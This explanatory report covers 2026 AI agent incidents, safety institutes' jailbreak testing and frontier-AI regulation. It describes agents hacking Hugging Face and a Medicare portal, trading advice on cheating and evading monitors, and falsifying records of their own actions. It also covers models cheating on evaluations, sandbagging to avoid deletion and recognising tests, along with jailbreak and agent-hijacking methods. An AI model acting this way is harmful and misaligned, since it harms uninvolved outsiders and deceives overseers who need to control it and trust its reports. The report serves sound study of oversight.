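Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. In AISI's test, agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Some of the gap may come from the search method, since Anthropic used AI to look for the incidents and reported only serious ones. Most of it probably comes from differences in the models and the set-up, so no single rate can describe how often agents misbehave. Even the lower rate matters when companies run agents on this scale, because a million runs of the same kind would produce about 21 break-ins.

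According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before its Hugging Face investigation. Most were probably less serious than the three described here. Fortune (2026) reports that in one incident, which lasted about two months, OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki to swap advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page.

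### Did the agents "go rogue"?

Some observers see these incidents as the first signs of loss of control. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said that current AI abilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. Obsolete also described the British case as a loss of control in its headline, *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*.

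An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by two writers known for their scepticism about environmental catastrophe, rejects this reading. They see little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition". In their account, the agents learned to cheat during training because undetected cheating earned rewards. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment, with its standard safeguards off. The writers say that every prominent incident involved models in tests designed to probe their limits, and that the alarm has distracted from the more obvious danger of people misusing AI. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer quoted by IT Brief UK, similarly thinks that "AI went rogue" wrongly describes the British case, in which an agent was pursuing the goal it was given.

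The two sides agree on much of what happened. OpenAI also traces the attack to rewarded cheating, impossible tasks and missing safeguards. It found that complex forms of cheating became more frequent during one of the main model's training runs, and that training then reinforced them. Those who call the attack a warning shot need only believe that agents like these can do serious damage while pursuing a trivial goal, not that the agents had a will of their own.

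None of the three cases was loss of control in the strict sense, because people could still stop the agents. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alarm. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some of those still running waited for it to return or told the others that their login details no longer worked. The agent that posted a workaround on the German wiki came closer to resisting correction, but the moderators were deleting its messages, not trying to shut it down. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but it took days to detect the problem in one case and weeks in the other.

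The sceptics' claim about test conditions also needs qualifying. The Medicare agent was in a test, but its task was to look up statistics, which hardly probes a model's limits. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released to the public, although its filters against hacking were off. The sceptics have a stronger case when they say there is no clear evidence of dangerous behaviour in released models with reasonable safeguards. AISI likewise saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

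If the British maintainer had approved the code, everyone who installed the software would have been at risk, whether or not the agent had a will. The sceptical explanation doesn't support moving money from overseeing developers to policing fraud. If the causes are badly designed rewards, unsolvable tasks and weak security, it is up to the companies that train and test the models to fix them. Police who trace scammers can't do that, but outside testers could check for these faults and regulators could require companies to correct them.

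The dispute matters more for predictions. If agents are repeating shortcuts that training rewarded, better training and tighter security should make incidents rarer. If a future model had aims that it protected from correction, the same training might teach it to hide them. The evidence from Hugging Face mostly fits the first explanation. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR found that they rarely tried to deceive humans. At least 96 of them falsified parts of the record of their own actions, but only in small trials, and the reasoning METR read was about fooling the scorer. The investigators could not rule out subtler deception missed by the AI models they used to read the evidence.

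### How does the damage compare with misuse?

Deliberate crime has so far done far more damage than the three autonomous cases. On 23 June, five days after the Medicare breach, an Australian clinic company learned that an attacker had accessed its data. The thief took consultation notes, pathology results and Medicare numbers from at least 21 clinics, according to the doctors' college RACGP. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier attacks in Australia, including one on the prescription service MediSecure that exposed the data of about 12.9 million people and helped push the company into administration. There is no indication that AI played a part in these crimes, so they don't show how much harm misuse of AI adds. But the autonomous cases also caused little known damage compared with confirmed misuse of AI, such as the Russian operation's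 theft of national identity records.

The damage has been small partly because of luck. At Hugging Face, one agent held login details that would have let it shut down or delete working servers. It refrained, noting the ethical risk, but continued with the intrusion. The agents were looking for information about a scorer. An equally capable group with a reason to destroy data could have done much more harm with the same access. In the British case, the outcome depended on one maintainer's judgment. These near misses don't count as damage, but they are relevant to how much damage to expect in future.

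The missing safeguards also make it risky to generalise from these cases to everyday use. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. An ordinary user's agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way.

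But the incidents still matter outside the laboratory. Testers switch off safeguards to learn what a model could do for a criminal who got round them, so the same conditions will recur. The agents also attacked people and companies that had not agreed to be part of a test. OpenAI expects other developers' models to reach similar abilities soon, including open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

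The Hugging Face and British tests lacked the filters that developers built mainly to stop criminals from using the models to hack. These filters react to what a model is doing, so they can also stop an agent that starts hacking on its own. METR did not test this, but thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions against Hugging Face.

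## Do safety institutes make misuse harder?

Safety institutes have made some AI models harder to misuse. Their staff look for ways around a model's safeguards and report them to the developer, which can fix the weaknesses. However, the published results measure how much work it takes to break a safeguard, which is a poor guide to how many crimes it prevents. Protection has also improved unevenly, with the clearest gains against biological misuse and smaller ones elsewhere.

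### What the institutes test

Much of the work of AI safety institutes is about criminals misusing AI. The first test results that the British institute (AISI) published, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report*. All but the last of these are mainly about misuse. Moving money from the institutes to crime-fighting would make more sense if they mainly studied AI systems that act on their own.

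By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. Most of its tests fall into three broad groups:

- Ability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous. For example, testers build an imitation of a company's network and see how far into it the model can get.
- Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a protected model help with a harmful request. The testers play the part of the criminal.
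- Conduct tests record what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, such as whether an agent stays within the limits of its task.

Safeguard tests are about misuse and conduct tests are about autonomous harm, but ability tests are useful for both, because a model that can't break into a network can't do so for a criminal or on its own initiative.

Between January and October 2026, AISI published about a dozen posts on hacking ability, biology, jailbreaks and fraud, and nearly as many on models that cheat, attack outsiders or might escape oversight. Post counts are a crude measure of effort, but they suggest that closing the institute would end about as much work on misuse as on autonomous harm. Some of the misuse work is close to the critics' priorities. In December 2025 the institute published plans to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and in February 2026 it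 began a project with the company ElevenLabs on the security of AI voices.

### A new name and more work on crime

The institute's focus on crime grew after 14 February 2025, when it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The technology news site UKTN (2025) reported that it took on a national security remit and dropped its work on bias, copyright and freedom of speech. By July it was recruiting a lead for its research on criminal misuse. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes criminals already using AI for cybercrime and impersonation scams, and warns that they may become faster and harder to detect.

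The fact-checking organisation Full Fact criticised the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. He said it was unclear who would deal with those harms if the government's institute didn't.

This objection is about ordinary failures, which account for a large share of recorded incidents. By excluding them, the new remit does leave out much known harm.

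AISI also still works on the risks from AI systems that act on their own. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, lists loss of control as one of the institute's research priorities. The report includes tests of whether models can copy themselves onto other computers, for example by buying computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. The best models' success rate on simplified versions of these tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, although AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The institute also leads a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend, which had backed 60 projects by February 2026.

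### How a test closes a loophole

The best-documented example of an institute making misuse harder is AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025. It began in May and continued through the release of two products, ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The goal was to stop people from using either product to make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle with five steps:

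1. OpenAI gave AISI early access to safeguards it had not yet released. It also provided versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users' conversations.
2. AISI's jailbreak specialists and biosecurity experts attacked the safeguards. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests.
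3. They reported what they found to OpenAI in private, because publishing a working jailbreak would help criminals. Over the whole project they sent more than a dozen detailed reports.
4. OpenAI made repairs. Some reports led it to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its rules or to retrain the programs that detect harmful content.
5. AISI attacked the repaired version, and the cycle began again. The two teams met about once a week.

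The unusual access made this work much more efficient. A safeguard system has several layers, so an outsider whose request fails may not know which layer stopped it. OpenAI let AISI switch layers off one at a time and look for weaknesses in each. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could keep trying after a criminal would have lost access.

AISI concluded that the project had substantially strengthened the safeguards. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many alerts. OpenAI's monitoring would therefore probably have caught an ordinary user who tried to develop one.

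In July 2025, the American institute found two weaknesses of a different kind in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The institute's experts at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent itself. The resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

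Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the same process. Both institutes tried to jailbreak early versions of the company's filters, and Anthropic fixed the flaws they found. One universal jailbreak exposed such a basic weakness that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that one jailbreak.

These accounts are good evidence that the institutes found real flaws and that developers fixed them, but weaker evidence of how much difference the institutes made. They come mainly from the companies, which gain from showing that their products are secure, and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* adds little beyond confirming that the work was voluntary and needed deep access. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other testing on the same safeguards, so it might have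 found some of the flaws anyway. Criminals would have struggled to find others, because they don't have AISI's access.

When a developer fixes a jailbreak in a product it runs on its own servers, the method stops working for every user at once, including users in countries where the police would never investigate. How much this reduces crime depends on how easily criminals can find another jailbreak or model.

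### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI has tried to measure how much safeguards have improved. It timed how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known method worked. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the experts had to invent a new method.

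AISI eventually broke both systems, and by the end of 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The comparison shows that strong safeguards are possible, but two systems are too few to establish how fast the industry as a whole is improving.

In the same report, AISI also found that some recent systems still gave way to simple, widely available jailbreaks, and that open-weight models were the hardest to protect. Even the best-protected models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak, and it was often much easier to get their help with other kinds of misuse than with biology. AISI gives two likely reasons for this difference. Companies sometimes monitor for only one type of request, and dangerous biology has fewer innocent uses than, say, computer security, so a filter can block it without annoying many legitimate users.

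AISI also found that differences in models' capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. It attributes most of the variation to how much effort and money companies put into their defences. If that is right, safeguards won't improve automatically as models become more capable, but outside pressure on companies could improve them.

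In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks, the number of hours an expert needs to find one will become a less useful measure of protection. But an automated search may need many attempts, which a developer's monitoring could detect.

The time an expert needs to break a safeguard is a poor measure of how many crimes it prevents, because jailbreaks can spread. Suppose a safeguard takes an expert seven hours to break, and 100 criminals want to get past it. If each had to find a method alone, most would probably give up. But if one succeeds and posts the method on a forum, the other 99 can copy it in minutes, until the developer blocks it.

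Even a successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily lead to a crime. AISI notes that its tests measure whether a model complied with a request, not whether the answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it. If a safeguard stops a criminal from using one model, they can switch to a weaker one and may still commit the crime.

Anthropic found no one using its best-protected models for malicious hacking. This is the closest available evidence on real crime, but it doesn't show how much of the protection is due to the institutes. Anthropic also restricts who may use Mythos, which would keep many criminals away regardless of its safeguards.

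AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but it argues that they can create an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it widely. For example, if a new model can find a type of software flaw that earlier models missed, a strong safeguard might give companies several months to fix those flaws before criminals have a model that can find them too, though this helps only if the companies use the time.

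### How much do chatbots help fraudsters?

Fraud accounts for much of the misuse in incident records, so it is a better test of the critics' argument than biology. In early 2026 AISI published a study of how much text-based AI models help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Earlier tests had mostly used single questions. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* describes longer exchanges that imitate how a criminal would work, from planning the scam to carrying it out. The imagined criminals were people with and without technical skills, and organised groups.

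AISI ran more than 20,000 tests on 14 models and scored the answers using criteria it had developed with law-enforcement experts. One score measured whether a fraudster could use the answer directly, and the other measured whether the answer gave better information than a basic web search.

Most answers were of little use, with 88.5% rated low on the first score and 67.5% on the second. Only 5 to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and almost all of these came from open-weight models with safeguards weakened or removed. Closed models with safeguards in place consistently refused harmful requests. Larger and newer models were no more helpful to fraudsters than other models.

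The study gives some support to both sides. Safeguards affected how much help a fraudster got, which counts against the idea that work on AI models is irrelevant to everyday crime. But five per cent of the 20,000 tests, or 1,000, still produced useful answers. A fraudster needs only one model that will help, and anyone can download one without safeguards, so persuading OpenAI or Anthropic to improve theirs won't stop a fraudster who knows where to look.

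Real fraudsters also use protected models. The Cambodian scam network gave ChatGPT tasks that may have looked innocent, such as translating messages. AISI tested this approach by splitting harmful tasks into harmless-looking pieces. The models helped more often, but their answers were still of limited use. The study did not measure how many more victims a gang can handle when a chatbot translates for it.

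A bigger limitation is that AISI tested only text, so the study can't show how much criminals gain from the cloned voices and fake videos used in many recorded frauds.

### The British and American bodies

The British and American institutes have similar formal powers but very different influence. In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the AI news outlet Transformer finds the much larger British institute more effective.

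| | Britain's AISI | The American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether it sees a model early | The developer | The developer |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Flaws credited to it in the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Several | None |
| Role in government | Feeds into regulation and works with Britain's cybersecurity agency | Tests models but has little say in decisions |
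| Publication of findings | Regular | Stopped in June 2026 |

The American institute may have found flaws even though none are credited to it, because developers may have left out those it reported in confidence. The difference in influence is better documented.

In 2026 the US government imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline for a time, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A government can therefore block a model even if its safety institute can't. But the American institute played only a minor part in these decisions. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the outcome depended mostly on a contest among the president's advisers.

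The institute's position has been unstable since 3 June 2025, when the government renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to the news site MeriTalk. The US Department of Commerce also told the institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which reduces neither misuse nor autonomous harm. In April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

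In June 2026 the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of AI models. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let it publish as much as possible. He argued that the institute's public reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

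The halt in publication matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones like ChatGPT. When an institute finds a jailbreak in ChatGPT, it can tell OpenAI privately, and OpenAI can fix it without anyone publishing the flaw. But the developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a public warning is one of the few ways to protect users. Without publication, outsiders also can't check whether the institute is doing its job.

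Some American findings still reached the public through Britain. In July 2026 Britain's AISI published a joint assessment with America's CAISI of the hacking ability of the AI model Kimi K3. The assessment found that Kimi K3 was less capable than the leading American closed models.

Part of the government's testing has also become secret. An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The institute is responsible for unclassified tests, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses it.

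The US institute has changed its name again, to CAISSI. The new name includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. By November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent director and still wasn't publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reports that officials had also recently asked it to report informally to a White House office.

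Some critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. The institute played a limited part in the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6 while it was independent, which gives the second view some weight. But if the White House can decide which findings become public, outsiders will have less reason to trust favourable ones.

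### Testing by consent

Early testing depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern within the institute and the British government. AISI had tested Mythos 5, even though that model, like Mythos 5.1 at the time, was available only to selected American organisations. Anthropic may have refused partly because the White House wanted American testers to examine new models first.

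The interruption seems to have been short, because AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But it showed how easily a developer can end the arrangement. An institute can still test a model after release, but its findings then come too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

Neither institute can block a release, which probably matters less for ordinary jailbreaks than for more serious findings. A developer has its own reasons to fix a jailbreak, since the repair may cost much less than a scandal. If testers concluded that a model was too dangerous to release at all, the developer would lose far more by following their advice.

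Testers also struggle to keep up. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes them as under pressure from both the fast pace of AI development and the rising cost of computing. AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulation of a company with secret research to protect. In December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had solved it, one of which, GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours. One of the models solved the test the first time AISI used it.

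That test had no human defenders and none of the usual safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. It therefore shows what the models can do, but not what a criminal could get from the public version. Governments and companies can use results like this to see where their defences need improving, but the results make misuse harder only if someone acts on them.

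AISI's own mistakes have also slowed its work. It paused its riskiest hacking tests after its agents targeted real people in July 2026. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access and setting up live monitoring.

### Models that suspect a test

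AI models increasingly recognise when someone may be testing them. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI published the research on 2 December as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This makes a good result harder to trust, although a model can consider that it is being tested without behaving differently.

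A model detecting signs of a test is a smaller problem for safeguard tests than for other tests. If a tester gets a protected model to explain how to make a weapon, the safeguard has failed even if the model detected the test. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen conversations, so what the model detects doesn't affect them. The main danger is false reassurance, because a model that detects signs of a test might refuse requests it would answer for a real criminal.

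Ability tests are more vulnerable, but mostly to underestimating what a model can do. A model that breaks into a simulated network within the rules clearly has the skill to do so, but one that fails might lack the skill or be hiding it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately gave enough wrong ones to fail.

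The researchers had created an artificial threat, so the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common. As of 2025, AISI had not detected any model doing this spontaneously in its tests. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic warns that a model might hide its abilities to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A person could also instruct a model to hide its abilities.

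Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. AISI ran five leading models through 475 hacking tests each, and all five sometimes cheated, for example by looking up answers online or attacking systems outside the task. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when testers asked about the cheating, the models identified it and called it wrong less than half the time. Unless testers check how a model got its result, its score can understate or overstate a dangerous ability.

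Test awareness undermines conduct tests the most, because these try to measure how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic estimated that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice in 43% of the records it audited for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 43% figure is lower than AISI's 96% at least partly because it counts only cases in which the awareness seemed to affect what the model did.

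cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reported how often this happened but gave little indication of how it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. It would be natural to assume that models behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI found the reverse in one study, described in *How we measure alignment*. Models that thought a lot about how they were being graded obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing one model with another.

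## What do rules for AI developers change?

So far, rules for AI developers have mainly changed what companies must write down, publish and report. The main laws cover catastrophes, whether a person or an AI system causes them, but hardly any everyday fraud or hacking. Critics are therefore right that these rules do little about most recorded misuse, though they do cover catastrophic misuse as well as AI systems acting on their own. No published study has measured how much harm of either kind the rules prevent.

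### The main rules

Four sets of rules matter most for developers of frontier models at the end of 2026:

- The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.
- California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.
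- New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a government review of models' hacking abilities before release. Taking part is voluntary.

| Rules | Misuse covered | Autonomous harm covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Less capable models and most fraud |
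| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, and models that evade control | Smaller disasters, and cyberattacks that people direct |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Hacking | Hacking | Biology, fraud, deepfakes, and developers who don't take part |

Both state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of their duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category at 10^25 calculations, a tenth as many. A voice-cloning program needs far less computation than either threshold, so neither state law would impose duties on the maker of a tool used to fake a call from a grandson.

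### Publishing a safety plan

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model from theft and how it responds to incidents. With each new model, the company must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

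The law doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before it needs safeguards. Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards once a model can shut down a national power grid without help. The developer can still sell a model without safeguards that can shut down a hospital network, because its promise doesn't cover that model. If it had promised safeguards for models that can shut down a hospital network and left them out, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

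The legislature acknowledged that major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. For them, the law mainly makes existing promises harder to drop. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits companies from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this language but asks companies to describe their methods "in detail". It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to run the scheme. The office can add reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the law could become stricter without a new vote.

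The EU requires more than publication. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta did not. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in another way that they do.

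Before releasing a model, a company that signed the safety chapter must send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and which events would change that judgment. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering results. But the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so the company can release the model the same day it submits the report.

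### Which dangers count

The EU's code requires companies to always assess four dangers, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three are mainly about misuse. Companies must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The code's examples include sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent.

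However, these duties cover only "systemic" risks, which come from the abilities of the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market. Romance scams would probably not count, because much older chatbots can write the scammers' messages.

California and New York share a narrower definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Some invented cases show where the limits fall:

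- A chatbot gives a terrorist expert help with a pathogen that could kill 60 people. This is misuse, and both laws cover it.
- An agent attacks a port's computers without instructions and could cause $2 billion in damage. This is autonomous harm, and both laws cover it.
- A gang uses a chatbot to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 pensioners. The total is also $2 billion, but neither law covers it, because these are separate thefts and people directed them.

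The condition about human oversight leaves a gap. If a hacker used a model to attack the same port, choosing the target and approving each step, the damage could again reach $2 billion. But on a plain reading, neither law would treat this as a catastrophic risk, because the model worked under human supervision. A court might decide otherwise if the hacker had only started the agent and left it running overnight. The two laws therefore cover AI hacking better when no criminal is directing it, even though criminals have directed much more of it so far.

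The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers only hacking and does not mention testing a model's knowledge of biology. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, so a government can evidently examine models and pursue criminals under the same order.

Other provisions of the AI Act cover some everyday abuse. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves and deepfakes have needed labels, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since 2 December, the Act has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million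 or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. That percentage is more than double what a frontier developer risks for neglecting catastrophic risks.

### Reporting incidents

All three laws require developers to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong, but the deadlines differ:

- Companies that signed the EU's code have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.
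- California allows 15 days.
- New York allows 72 hours.

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In California and New York, a developer generally has to report an incident only if someone has died or suffered bodily injury, or if the harm has reached the catastrophic scale. Even without such harm, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. California's bill was broader until late amendments limited some types of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

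The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have been reportable under either state's definition, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. If the website had been European and the breach had counted as serious, the EU's code would have required a report within five days of discovery. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A five-day reporting deadline wouldn't have brought the news any sooner, since OpenAI disclosed its role the day after tracing the attack to its agents. The longer delay came earlier, while the agents' activity went unnoticed, and a deadline that starts with discovery can't shorten that delay.

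Outsiders will learn little from these reports. California keeps them confidential and publishes only an anonymized summary each year, starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. Secrecy may encourage companies to report more candidly, and it keeps attack methods that work away from criminals. But a company may not hear about a weakness it shares with the company that reported it, unless officials pass on a warning.

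### Letting outsiders check

Lawmakers have been more reluctant to require audits than to use any other tool. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law only requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment and report how much outsiders were involved.

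The EU's code goes further, since companies are expected to use independent evaluators or explain why they didn't. The AI Office can also demand documents and test a model itself. But much still depends on what companies choose to tell the office. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about computing power and test results.

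California partly makes up for its lack of auditors by protecting employees who report problems. If employees who handle serious safety incidents tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules could bring out facts that an auditor would miss, but they cover only employees who handle safety incidents. An accountant who overheard that the company had ignored a dangerous test result would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law.

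### Delaying a release

None of the four sets of rules requires developers to get a government's permission before releasing a model. New York came closest. The bill its legislature first passed would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The final text drops this prohibition. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

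The executive order requests only a voluntary delay. A developer can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The order also states that its section on releases does not authorise a mandatory licence.

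The EU's AI Office can order a developer to correct a released model or take it off the market, but it would have to use that power against companies whose government is hostile to European regulation. The clearest case so far of a government holding back a released model comes from the United States, and it did not involve any law written for AI developers.

### The restriction on Fable

On Friday 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the executive order, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, DW reports. Late that night Anthropic shut off both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

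The US government's stated concern was misuse, specifically that people could jailbreak Anthropic's models and use them for malicious purposes, according to *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026). This makes it hard to argue that holding back models addresses only the risk of AI systems going out of control.

A group of cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban. They argued that the same jailbreak worked on other models, and that defenders were losing a strong tool while the country's adversaries advanced, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. If they were right about the jailbreak, criminals could switch to another model, and the ban would have hurt defenders more than attackers. Some export law specialists also doubted that the government had the authority to impose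 it.

On 26 June the government let selected government organisations use Mythos again. It withdrew the whole restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

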